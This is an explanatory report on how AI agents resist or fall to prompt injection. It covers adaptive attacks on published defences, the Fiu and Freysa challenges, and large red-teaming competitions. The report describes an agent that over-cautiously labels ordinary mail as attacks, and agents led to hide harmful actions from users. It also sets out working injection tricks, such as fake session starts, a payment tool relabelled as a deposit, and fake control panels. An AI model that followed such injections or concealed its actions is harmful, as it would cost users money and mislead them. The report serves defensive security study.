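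NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues that security tests have to keep changing because attackers adapt. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also cites an earlier CAISI evaluation, which found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading US models and in some cases gave away users' login credentials.

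### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested the extent of this problem by attacking 12 published defences, each with the method they thought most likely to work. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the promising ones to produce the next batch. In a gradient attack, the attacker uses the target's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text should help. Nasr and colleagues consider this method unreliable for language models, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. Their reinforcement-learning attack uses the scores to train a language model to write texts that break one particular defence. Their search attack has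 a language model produce variations on the best texts so far, without training it. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's own attacks, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%. Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. The table gives the highest success rate that an automated attack achieved against each defence.

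| Defence | How it works | Success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted from untrusted text | Over 95% (search) |
| Prompt sandwiching | The user's request appears again after the untrusted text | Over 95% (search) |
| RPO | An automatically tuned instruction discourages harmful answers | 98% (reinforcement learning) |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against jailbreaks | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
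| StruQ | Training on injections | Every case tested (reinforcement learning) |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on injections, for agents | 96% (search) |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% each (search) |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% (search) |
| Data Sentinel | A test model must repeat a secret key despite the input | Every case tested (reinforcement learning) |
| MELON | A second run without the user's request reveals suspicious tool calls | 95% (search) |

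One attack on prompt sandwiching presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Reminding the model of the user's request doesn't help against this, because the attacker's step appears to be part of that request. An attack on the Protect AI detector was written like a routine office rule about record-keeping, which a classifier can't block without also blocking real office rules. Most successful attacks on StruQ and the other trained models imitated messages from the system.

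The MELON defence runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON treats it as coming from the data rather than the user. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON works. When the attacking model had that information, it wrote injections that told the agent to ignore them if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%. The second run also adds to the cost of every task, even when there is no attack.

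Human attackers did at least as well as the automated attacks. They produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, people collectively broke every case, while the search attack broke 69%. A defence that withstands an automated attacker may still be weak against people.

Some features of the study made attacks easier. Attackers could see how confident a classifier was that a text was malicious, which a stranger emailing a firm's assistant could not, and in the StruQ tests they only had to make the model print a particular phrase. RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks and have little to do with agents that pay bills. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages across defences, because they tested each defence on the benchmark its developers had used.

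Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, so a 95% attack success rate may have taken many hours or very few. Their study is strong evidence that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks means little, but much weaker evidence about how many real attackers a given defence would deter. They think classifiers are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, and most of the payloads that researchers have found on the live web are unsophisticated.

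Other teams have obtained similar results, with some variation. Narisetty and colleagues report that a gradient attack broke StruQ almost completely on one benchmark. On the same scale from 0 to 1, SecAlign, the predecessor of MetaSecAlign, scored 0.88 on that benchmark but 0.46 on another. Both defences also made the model less useful under attack.

Nasr and colleagues point to one kind of training with a better record. In image recognition, training on a fixed collection of attacks failed in the same way, but training against an attacker who kept inventing new ones during training produced real resistance, at least to the kinds of attack that attacker used. OpenAI and Google use automated attackers to generate training examples, which is closer to this method than StruQ's training was. This may partly explain why recent commercial models do better than the defences in the table.

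### Searching for different kinds of attack

If training only protects against the kinds of attack it included, the automated attacker has to find many kinds, but attackers built to succeed as often as possible tend to find few. Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. They also cite an experiment in which extra training on attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. Zorz reported a similar effect.

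The same gap can distort a test. Suppose that R<sub>c</sub> is the share of scenarios in which a model survives the best attacker who is limited to one class of technique, c. An attacker can choose any class, so the model is only as robust as its weakest one. If a test covers a set of classes S out of all the classes C, then

min<sub>c∈S</sub> R<sub>c</sub> ≥ min<sub>c∈C</sub> R<sub>c</sub>

Leaving out a class of attack can therefore only make the model look more robust than it is. Damianakis and Psounis illustrate this with figures from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. An adaptive attacker with 150 attempts broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios. When the attacker could only use text that faked the start of a new conversation turn, the figure rose to 64%, so the unrestricted attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

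AutoPI, which Damianakis and Psounis built in response, works through their earlier catalogue of injection techniques. The catalogue groups injections by how the text is constructed, into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Some injections fake their source, for example, while others obscure their wording, apply social pressure or set up a fictional scene. For each test scenario, AutoPI starts with a standard template. A language model then writes one short injection for each sub-technique, fitted to the user's task and the style of the surrounding document. If an injection fails, a judge model reads the record of the agent's run and gives a reason, and the first model tries other versions of the same technique. AutoPI needs no access to the target's internals and no advance training, and in its full form it makes up to 529 attempts per scenario.

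Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI on AgentDojo against two current models with no added defences. One was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model of moderate size. AgentDojo's standard template succeeded against it in 10.4% of scenarios. The full version of AutoPI succeeded in 42.9%, and a version that only reworked the template succeeded in 68.2%. Climbing the Hill, a competing attacker trained by reinforcement learning, reached 84.1%. Its first attempt alone succeeded in 42.6%, so much of its advantage over the template comes from better-written attacks, not from repetition.

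AutoPI's successful attacks were more varied, using 31 of the 34 techniques compared with 21 for Climbing the Hill, which included an appeal to authority in over 99% of its successes. But AutoPI writes its attacks using the same catalogue used to count the techniques, and an attacker with more successes or attempts has more chances to cover it. When Damianakis and Psounis compared equal numbers of successes, AutoPI's lead shrank, with 22.9 techniques against 20.4 for the best rival.

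The other target, Claude Haiku 5.5, was far more resistant. Out of 97 scenarios, the template succeeded in four, the full version of AutoPI in six, and the best rivals in five. The paper describes this as a success rate 20% to 50% higher than that of other recent attackers, but the difference is one or two scenarios. The low numbers for every attacker are more interesting than the gap between them. AutoPI ran the agent about 44,500 times and succeeded in only two more scenarios than the template had on the first attempt.

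This is some of the best public evidence that a well-trained model can withstand adaptive attacks, because the testers didn't work for the model's developer and published their attacks. But Qwen3.6-35B wrote the attacks, and a stronger model might have found more. AutoPI attacks only through wording, and doesn't use optimised strings of meaningless characters or choose where to place the injection. Damianakis and Psounis couldn't afford to attack the strongest models, such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.

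### What developers report

Most of the figures for the strongest models come from their developers. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) that the model matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the document. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, a single prompt injection attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces these results along with those for other companies' models on the same benchmark. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0%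 of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

An outside firm built that benchmark, but the test was less independent and less adaptive than it sounds. Damianakis and Psounis say that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from Gray Swan's public competition. If Anthropic did this for Opus 5, the 15 attempts were 15 existing attacks, and no attacker adapted after a failure. Skilled people wrote those attacks to win prizes, so this is still a harder test than AgentDojo's template. The comparison with other companies' models uses the same test for every model, but a competitor published it.

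In Anthropic's other well-known result, for browser agents, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The May 2026 results for Opus 4.8 are a reason to be cautious about that headline. Without safeguards, and with the model set to reason before acting, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, VentureBeat reported. Safeguards reduced the rate to 0.5%, and when Anthropic also turned reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments. The model's own training was therefore responsible for only part of that zero result, and anyone who connects a model to their own software may not get the same safeguards.

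Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. In tests that Anthropic published in February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat, and the rate rose steeply with repeated attempts. An assistant that pays bills by clicking through a bank's website also operates a computer through its screen, so the coding result is of very little use for judging its risk.

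OpenAI has published fewer comparable results. Its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection only in a section on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and tests only attacks that OpenAI already knew about. The card reports a robustness score, where higher is better, so readers must convert it before comparing it with an attack success rate. The 20.0% figure in Anthropic's comparison is for GPT-5.6 Sol and shouldn't be applied to GPT-6 Astra.

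Google's figures of 40% and 64% come from an adaptive attacker with ten times as many attempts as in Anthropic's Gray Swan test, and they are for Gemini 3.8 Flash, not Gemini 4 Argon. The harder test could account for most of the gap between these figures and Anthropic's 2.0%. A company that attacks its own model more thoroughly will publish a higher number, so buyers who pick the model with the lowest number could be favoring the company with the weakest test.

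Such figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic announced a newer model on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), and the results for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 don't cover it.

### Does a low rate protect money and credentials?

On an optimistic reading, attacks have become too expensive for most attackers, and the results for Haiku 5.5 support this. An attacker would have to pay for tens of thousands of agent runs to succeed in two more scenarios, and a thief looking for quick money would probably choose another target. A stranger who emails the firm's assistant also gets little of the feedback that AutoPI receives after every attempt, and each failed email gives somebody another chance to notice the attack.

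Attacks still sometimes succeed, which supports a pessimistic reading. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can defeat it in a day. That standard is too strict for an assistant that only sorts newsletters, because its owner would lose little, but it is much more reasonable for one that can empty a bank account. PYMNTS, reporting on an earlier Anthropic browser agent, described even a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

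Many agents are commercial products, so an attacker can subscribe to the same one a victim uses, fill a test mailbox with invented bills and practise there. The attacker then sees every response, and no victim receives a failed attempt. An attack that works in rehearsal may still fail on a particular user's agent, because that user's instructions and emails will be different. But the attacker only has to find a working attack once, and can then send it to everyone who uses the product until the developer finds out and retrains the model.

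Low attack success rates are therefore more valuable to some owners than to others. Someone whose assistant reads mail and drafts replies for her to check gets most of the benefit, because few attackers would make the effort to adapt for what they could gain. For an assistant that can pay new accounts without asking, the same rate mainly makes a successful attack more expensive, and the attack may still be worthwhile if the account holds enough money. A classifier from the same developer adds less protection than its own test results suggest if the attacker can practise against the model and the classifier together. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several classifiers didn't stop their attacks. Systems such as Progent and CaMeL avoid relying on the model's judgement by enforcing rules in the software that carries out its tool calls.

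## What have open challenges to break agents found?

Open challenges invite the public to break an agent, usually for a prize. In a 2026 challenge with a single agent as the target, an email assistant kept its secret through more than 6,000 emails. In another single-agent challenge, in 2024, an agent guarding a cryptocurrency prize resisted 481 messages but paid out on the 482nd. In two larger competitions with many models and tasks, attackers succeeded in roughly 3% of attempts, or tens of thousands of times.

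### An assistant that kept its secret

In February 2026 the developer Fernando Irarrázaval published the email address of his AI assistant, Fiu, and offered money to anyone who could make it reveal the contents of a file called secrets.env. Programmers commonly use that name for a file of API keys and passwords. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. It could open the file and send email, so it could have leaked the secret in a single reply.

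Fiu had about fifteen lines of defensive instructions. They prohibited it from revealing, quoting or paraphrasing the file, and from handing over credentials, changing its own configuration, running code or sending data out on instructions from an email. According to the challenge's web page, HackMyClaw (2026), Fiu was also told not to reply without its owner's approval, but nothing in the software enforced this.

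The prize began at $100, according to Cryptoast's *Cet agent IA a résisté à plus de 6 000 tentatives*. By 26 February it had reached $1,000, with $100 from Irarrázaval, $200 from Corgea, $500 from Abnormal AI and $200 from an anonymous donor.

Fiu received 400 emails within two hours of the link appearing on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Three days later, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reported 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders. In June, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reported more than 6,000 emails from over 2,000 people, none of whom had extracted the secret. By then Irarrázaval had spent more than $500 on running the model, and Cryptoast reports that he ended the challenge because it cost too much.

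The senders tried invented emergencies, a compliance audit with a 24-hour deadline, a message from Fiu's future self and a question about what the file did not contain. Some wrote in French, Spanish or Italian, and one posed as an OpenClaw administrator. Irarrázaval wrote in February that blunt commands to ignore instructions failed immediately, while fake support tickets and appeals to authority "got closer". He gave no measure of closeness, so this is only his impression.

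He also concluded that fifteen simple lines of instructions were enough, and that nobody succeeded probably because Opus 4.6 was such a capable model. To separate these explanations, he would have needed to run Opus 4.6 without the instructions, or a weaker model with them. An anecdote in *HackMyClaw*, the Hacker News thread that hentrep (2026) started, supports the second explanation. A commenter had also told his OpenClaw agent, which ran on the open model Kimi K2.5, never to divulge secrets. It volunteered them to his friends anyway, because it got confused about whom it was talking to.

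### What weakens the result

The challenge's biggest weakness is that attackers got almost no replies. Irarrázaval had wanted Fiu to answer everyone but found it too expensive, so only once did he have it send a snarky reply to the last 50 attackers. Most senders therefore couldn't tell whether Fiu had read their email, misunderstood it or come close to obeying. The attackers who broke the twelve published defences relied on this kind of feedback to improve their next attempt.

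The ban on replies also made the task harder, because a successful email had to persuade Fiu both to reveal the file and to send a message without approval. An email that persuaded Fiu to read the file but not to reply would have counted as a failed attack.

Irarrázaval, posting as cuchoi in the Hacker News thread, defended the ban as realistic because he thought most people would run OpenClaw that way. He's probably right that many owners want to approve outgoing mail. But in his February post he conceded that feedback helps an attacker, writing that a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. He had also put Fiu's configuration online by then, so a determined attacker could have built a copy and practised on it in private. Few people had much reason to go to that trouble for a prize of at most $1,000, and the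 average sender wrote about three emails.

Fiu also read its mail in batches, every hour at first and later every three hours to save money. At 4,000 emails in three days, an hourly batch would have averaged more than 50. On the first day, a commenter called jimrandomh predicted that the defender would win because a disguised request for secrets.env is much easier to recognise when it arrives with twenty undisguised ones. Irarrázaval agreed that batching affected the exercise and said that creating a new assistant for every email would cost more.

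He confirmed the problem in his June account. When the first few emails in a batch were obvious injections, the agent became more likely to treat everything after them as suspicious, so he changed the set-up to give each email a fresh context. The total of 6,000 therefore combines results from two tests. Only the one with fresh contexts resembles an ordinary inbox, where a single attack arrives among invoices and newsletters.

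Batching may also have helped some attackers. Another commenter said he had won a similar contest, against older models, by making his text look like the end of one session and the start of another, with other people's attacks on either side. This only works if the model reads several messages together.

Around the 500th email, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise" rather than ordinary malicious activity. More than nine-tenths of the emails came after that. When people wrote to congratulate it on reaching the top of Hacker News, it told one of them that such congratulations could be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets. Irarrázaval acknowledged in the thread that hundreds of suspicious emails put the agent on alert and made the exercise less realistic. The fresh contexts removed the influence of neighbouring emails, but a saved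 note can still affect every later session unless somebody deletes it. One commenter recommended also resetting the agent's files between emails.

It is also unclear how many of the 6,000 emails actually tested the model. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began skipping messages, saying they looked like more of the same, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Google suspended the mailbox for three days because the traffic triggered its fraud detection. A commenter speculated that Gmail's spam filter might be removing most of the attacks before Fiu saw them. Emails that Fiu skipped or never received provide no evidence about the model.

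The challenge didn't measure useful work, which matters because an agent can keep any secret by refusing everything. A commenter called RIMR asked for proof that Fiu could still do tasks for its owner. Fiu's job was only to read and summarise emails, nearly all of which were attacks. The public log suggests that caution made Fiu less useful. On the first day, another commenter, tylervigen, noticed that Fiu was labelling almost all incoming mail as an attack, including the kind of message it had earlier called a friendly hello.

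Irarrázaval suggested that agents should perhaps assume every email is an injection. Others replied that this would make agents useless for legitimate mail, such as customers' questions. If the small firm's assistant treated every electricity bill as fraudulent, it would never pay a forged one, but it would also leave the real ones unpaid, and the firm would eventually lose power.

The secret was an easy one to protect because the instructions named the file that attackers wanted, but an owner can't list in advance everything a thief might want from a mailbox. The challenge also didn't test some of the most damaging actions that look like normal work, such as forwarding a password-reset message or paying a supplier's "new" account.

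The same model in the same agent may behave differently depending on how email reaches it. A commenter, veganmosfet, claimed to have hijacked OpenClaw running on Opus 4.6 through an automatic Gmail connection, and blamed OpenClaw for labelling the untrusted text as a user message. The forum comment is unverified, but the explanation is plausible because developers train models to give user messages more authority than tool results.

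Irarrázaval wrote in June that he was less worried about prompt injection than before. His experiment supports a modest version of that view. A well-trained model with short, specific rules can resist thousands of mostly one-off emails from people who get no feedback, which many security professionals would not have predicted in 2024. Willison (2026), commenting on *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, was also surprised, but pointed out that 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out success by someone with a more sophisticated approach.

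### An agent that paid out

Freysa is the best-known example of an agent that withstood many attempts to break it before one succeeded. In November 2024 its developers gave it control of a cryptocurrency fund and instructed it never to transfer the money. Anyone could pay a fee to send Freysa a message. The fee rose from about $10 to more than $400, and most of each fee went into the fund. The conversation was public, so players could study Freysa's replies to earlier attempts.

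The first 481 messages to Freysa failed, but the 482nd won the whole fund, worth about $47,000. That message imitated the start of a new session with new instructions, redefined the tool for sending money as one for accepting it, and then offered a contribution to the fund. Calling the tool now seemed consistent with protecting the money, so the model called it without being asked to break its rule, and the software transferred everything.

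Freysa's attackers had several advantages over Fiu's. They typed directly into the conversation, saw every answer and played for a much larger sum, and they faced a late-2024 model with less training against injections than Opus 4.6. The rising fee discouraged casual attempts and gave the players who remained near the end a reason to think carefully before sending anything. Fiu's senders could write for free, and some sent many quick variations.

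A rule such as "never transfer the money" protects the fund only if the model correctly recognises which action is a transfer. The attacker won by changing what the action appeared to mean, while leaving the rule in place. This method is relevant to any agent that can make payments.

Outside contests, people have also attacked agents that hold money. Cryptoast mentions in passing that someone used a request in Morse code to divert the equivalent of $200,000 held by xAI's Grok. It does not explain how the payment went through, so it is largely unclear which defence failed.

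### Two large competitions

A challenge with one agent and one secret can't show whether the result depends on the model, the task or luck. Gray Swan's larger Agent Red Teaming challenge, held in 2025, varied both the models and the tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models, in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attacks made an agent violate its policy, for example by disclosing private data or taking a forbidden financial action.

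That is about one success in 30 attempts. But Zou and colleagues also found that nearly all the agents they tested violated most of their policies within 10 to 100 attempts, which an attacker could make in an afternoon.

Gray Swan's next large competition was the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Dziemian and colleagues reported on in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models for a prize pool of $40,000. The Agent Red Teaming challenge had covered agents that call tools, and the Arena added coding agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen. It allowed only indirect injections, such as those placed in a product review or a code comment.

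Anthropic proposed the competition, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper. All three companies also had models in the competition. The organisers reduced the scope for bias by replacing the models' names with false ones that differed for each participant. Most models also attracted a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160.

In a typical scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email and tries to make the assistant mark a different email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline. The organisers deliberately chose harmful actions close to the agent's current task. An assistant sorting email has good reason to mark messages as read, so the action doesn't look suspicious.

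### How the Arena judged an attack

Two judges decided whether an attack had succeeded. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action by comparing its tool calls or mouse clicks with the expected pattern. A language model then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, without seeing the injected text. One criterion was always whether the answer concealed both the injection and the harmful action. Some scenarios also required the agent to mislead the user about what it had done. The attack had to score above 7 on every criterion.

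A program and a language model both judged 32 of the 41 scenarios. The program alone judged seven, and the language model alone judged two. The organisers chose the threshold of 7 from experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data.

The challenge included concealment because most users read only the final answer. They could inspect the record of tool calls, but these records are often too long to check carefully. If the answer looks normal, the user is likely to accept it, which gives the attacker more time.

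Because an attack counts as successful only if the agent also conceals the harmful action, the published rates are too low for anyone mainly worried about money. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases, which gives an attack success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 0.5% and concealed the action in about 24% of the cases where it took it. This implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times the published rate.

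### A low rate and many broken scenarios

Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smaller models, and 4.8% for Kimi K2.

Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These counts leave out four scenarios from a trial round. Attackers made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of more than 300 per scenario, and roughly 60 succeeded, or 0.5%. That rate is the better guide to the risk from an attacker who can send only one email, but the 35% matters more if the attacker can try hundreds of times and needs only one success.

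Opus 4.5 still held up in more scenarios than its 0.5% attack success rate alone would suggest. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed and attackers had spread their attempts evenly, they would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke only 13. Some tasks were therefore probably much safer than others, though attackers may have tried harder on some of them. A buyer would need to know which tasks failed, because an average across home automation, code review and payments doesn't accurately describe the risk in any one of them.

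Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called tools (4.8% of attempts) than against agents that operated a computer through its screen (3.1%) or coding agents (2.5%). Opus 4.5 was an exception, with a higher rate for computer use (1.1%) than for tool use (0.6%). Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of computer-use attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did better because those scenarios used transcripts of real coding sessions, which may have resembled the models' safety training. Many other scenarios used simulated tools. If realism explains the lower rate, the higher figures for tool use may overstate the danger in real deployments. The organisers plan to use more real transcripts and tools, which should help settle this.

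### Successes that kept coming

The number of successful attacks on each model rose almost in a straight line as attempts accumulated. For most of the competition, the line didn't flatten as it would have if attackers were running out of weaknesses to exploit, or steepen as it would have if they were learning to break the model at will. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that even the more robust models remain vulnerable to persistent attackers.

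In practical terms, each success had a fairly stable price, about 200 attempts for Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The straight lines don't prove that participants kept discovering new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario. An attack with one word changed counted again. The lines for several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, have a steeper stretch between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think this may be where somebody found an effective method and others reused it. A small number of skilled people also disproportionately influenced the results.

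The most widely successful method was to tell the model that the conversation was a simulation and present a fake control panel, so that the attacker's commands looked like privileged system settings. One participant reused this template in 63 nearly identical submissions, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who trained a model against it would stop many of the recorded attacks at once, but might learn little about how to stop a different template.

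### Which attacks work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all 13 models and two others to see whether attacks that worked on one model would work on another. Attacks that had broken strong models usually worked on weak ones, but the reverse was rare.

| Model that the attack first broke | Success on other models | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
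|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 44–81% | Not a transfer |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Over 10% on each | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 1% on Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models | 0% |

Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks on strong models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks work on weak models. This may be true, but selection could produce much of the same pattern. An attack that works on a strong model should also work on weaker ones, whatever the mechanism. The 44 attacks also came from the 13 scenarios in which Opus 4.5 failed, and those scenarios may have been easier to attack on every model.

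Whatever the cause, this pattern means that an attacker who doesn't know which model a firm's assistant uses could develop an attack on the strongest one available and have a good chance against the others. Replaying attacks that broke an older or weaker model is also a limited test of a strong one, because most will fail even if new attacks would succeed.

The organisers published only 95 attacks on Qwen, none of which worked on the commercial models with private weights. They gave each company the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI. Withholding the strong attacks is reasonable because they could harm users, but a new model's resistance to the 95 public ones would be very little evidence that it is robust.

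Many of the attacks that succeeded in the competition failed when the researchers reran them on the same model, although those against the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Language models can respond differently to the same input, and the competition judged each submission only once. An attacker who needs a payment to go through on the first try would need a more reliable attack, but one who can send the same email to thousands of people would not.

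### What made models resistant

The competition produced little evidence that more capable models are safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with models' scores on a benchmark of difficult science questions and found only a weak correlation (r = −0.31), which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the benchmark, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

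The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more, which agrees with the results of the Agent Red Teaming challenge. Among Anthropic's models, the larger ones were more resistant. Zverev and colleagues had found the opposite tendency in older models. The results may differ because they measured something different, but newer safety training is also a plausible reason.

Meta trained SecAlign-70B specifically to withstand injections, but it was still among the open models that Dziemian and colleagues describe as generally less robust.

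The choice of persuasion technique made little difference. The organisers used language models to sort the attacks into 27 strategies. The most successful, fake reasoning that imitates the model's own, worked in 4.3% of cases, compared with an average of 3.2% for all attempts. The next two were telling the agent to switch off its critical thinking (4.1%) and offering rewards or making threats (4.0%). Fake reasoning did much better in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, but most models in the Arena ran with their own reasoning switched off, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Each attack also used about four strategies on average, so it's hard to tell how much any one of them contributed.

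### What the competition left out

Some of the Arena's rules favoured attackers, who knew more than a stranger would. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn. The organisers also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally surround their models, so a commercial product with its filters on might have done better than the same model in the Arena.

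Other rules favoured the models. The single-turn limit stopped attackers from building trust over several emails, as Irarrázaval thought a patient attacker would. Attackers also could not plant a false memory and wait for it to take effect. The "upper bound" therefore applies only to attacks that the rules allowed.

Ten of the 13 models ran with reasoning switched off, which could have made them easier or harder to break. In the transfer tests, attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 in 30% of cases with reasoning and 35% without, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest model to break, had reasoning on. The Kimi K2 comparison is small and covers only one model, so it can't show how reasoning would have affected the others.

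The models are also out of date. The Arena tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and their developers have since released several newer models. The transfer tests already showed some improvement, with the same attacks succeeding in 45% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. That comparison probably overstates the improvement, because nobody had adapted the attacks to the newer model. To keep the results current, Dziemian and colleagues intend to hold new rounds every quarter with new scenarios and current models.

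### Comparing Fiu with the competitions

| Challenge | Attempts | Successes | What attackers could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiu (2026) | Over 6,000 emails | 0 | Almost no replies |
| Freysa (2024) | 482 messages | 1, which ended the game | Every reply, including those to other players |
| Agent Red Teaming (2025) | 1.8 million | Over 60,000 | The agent's responses |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (2026) | 271,588 | 8,648 | The conversation before the injection and the agent's response |

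If attacks on Fiu had succeeded as often as those on Opus 4.5 in the Arena, about 30 of the 6,000 emails would have extracted the secret. Fiu used a newer model, Opus 4.6, which may be more resistant. But the challenges also differed in ways that could account for the whole gap. Arena participants made nearly 600 attempts each on average, compared with three for Fiu's senders, and could see the agent's responses before choosing which attacks to submit. Their attacks also weren't batched with dozens of crude ones.

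The harmful action also differed, because Fiu would have had to reveal a file that its instructions named and told it to protect, while attackers in the Arena wanted something that looked like part of the agent's job. Fiu's success is therefore better evidence that an agent can protect a clearly labelled password than that it can recognise a dishonest change to a payment. The small firm's assistant would face both problems. A well-trained model should recognise that a request to email the key file to a stranger is suspicious, but a dishonest payment may be harder to spot because the owner asked the assistant to pay suppliers.

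## What does a long run of failed attacks prove?

A short calculation can turn a long run of failed attacks into an upper limit on how often attacks of the same kind are likely to succeed. The run is much weaker evidence about other kinds of attack, or about an attacker who prepares better than the people in the test did.

### Calculating the limit

Suppose that every attack has the same chance p of succeeding, and that no attack affects the outcome of another. One attack fails with probability 1 − p, so n attacks in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p were large, a long run of failures would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians usually stop believing in coincidences that happen less than one time in 20, so they solve

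(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If all n attacks fail, the success rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 95% means that if the true rate were above this limit, at least 95% of such tests would have produced a success.

In Irarrázaval's challenge, 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from the assistant Fiu, so the limit is 0.05%. But those emails came from about 2,000 people, and one person's emails tend to resemble each other. If each sender counts as one trial, the limit is 0.15%, and it applies to the chance that a sender succeeds with at least one email.

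What counts as one trial matters even more for the browser test of Claude Opus 5, in which no attack got past the safeguards. Anthropic gave the attacker ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, so the result can be counted as 1,290 failed attempts or as 129 scenarios in which no attack succeeded.

| Test with no successes | What counts as a trial | Trials | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiu | One email | 6,000 | 0.05% |
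| Fiu | One sender | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Opus 5 in a browser, with safeguards | One attempt | 1,290 | 0.23% |
| Opus 5 in a browser, with safeguards | One scenario | 129 | 2.3% |
| Claude Code, three models pooled | One attempt | 720 | 0.42% |

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. The 6,000 failures are consistent with a true leak rate for Fiu of either 0.05% or one in a million. At 0.05%, another 1,000 emails of the same kind would have a 39% chance of causing at least one leak, since 1 − (1 − 0.0005)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.39. At one in a million, the chance would be 0.1%.

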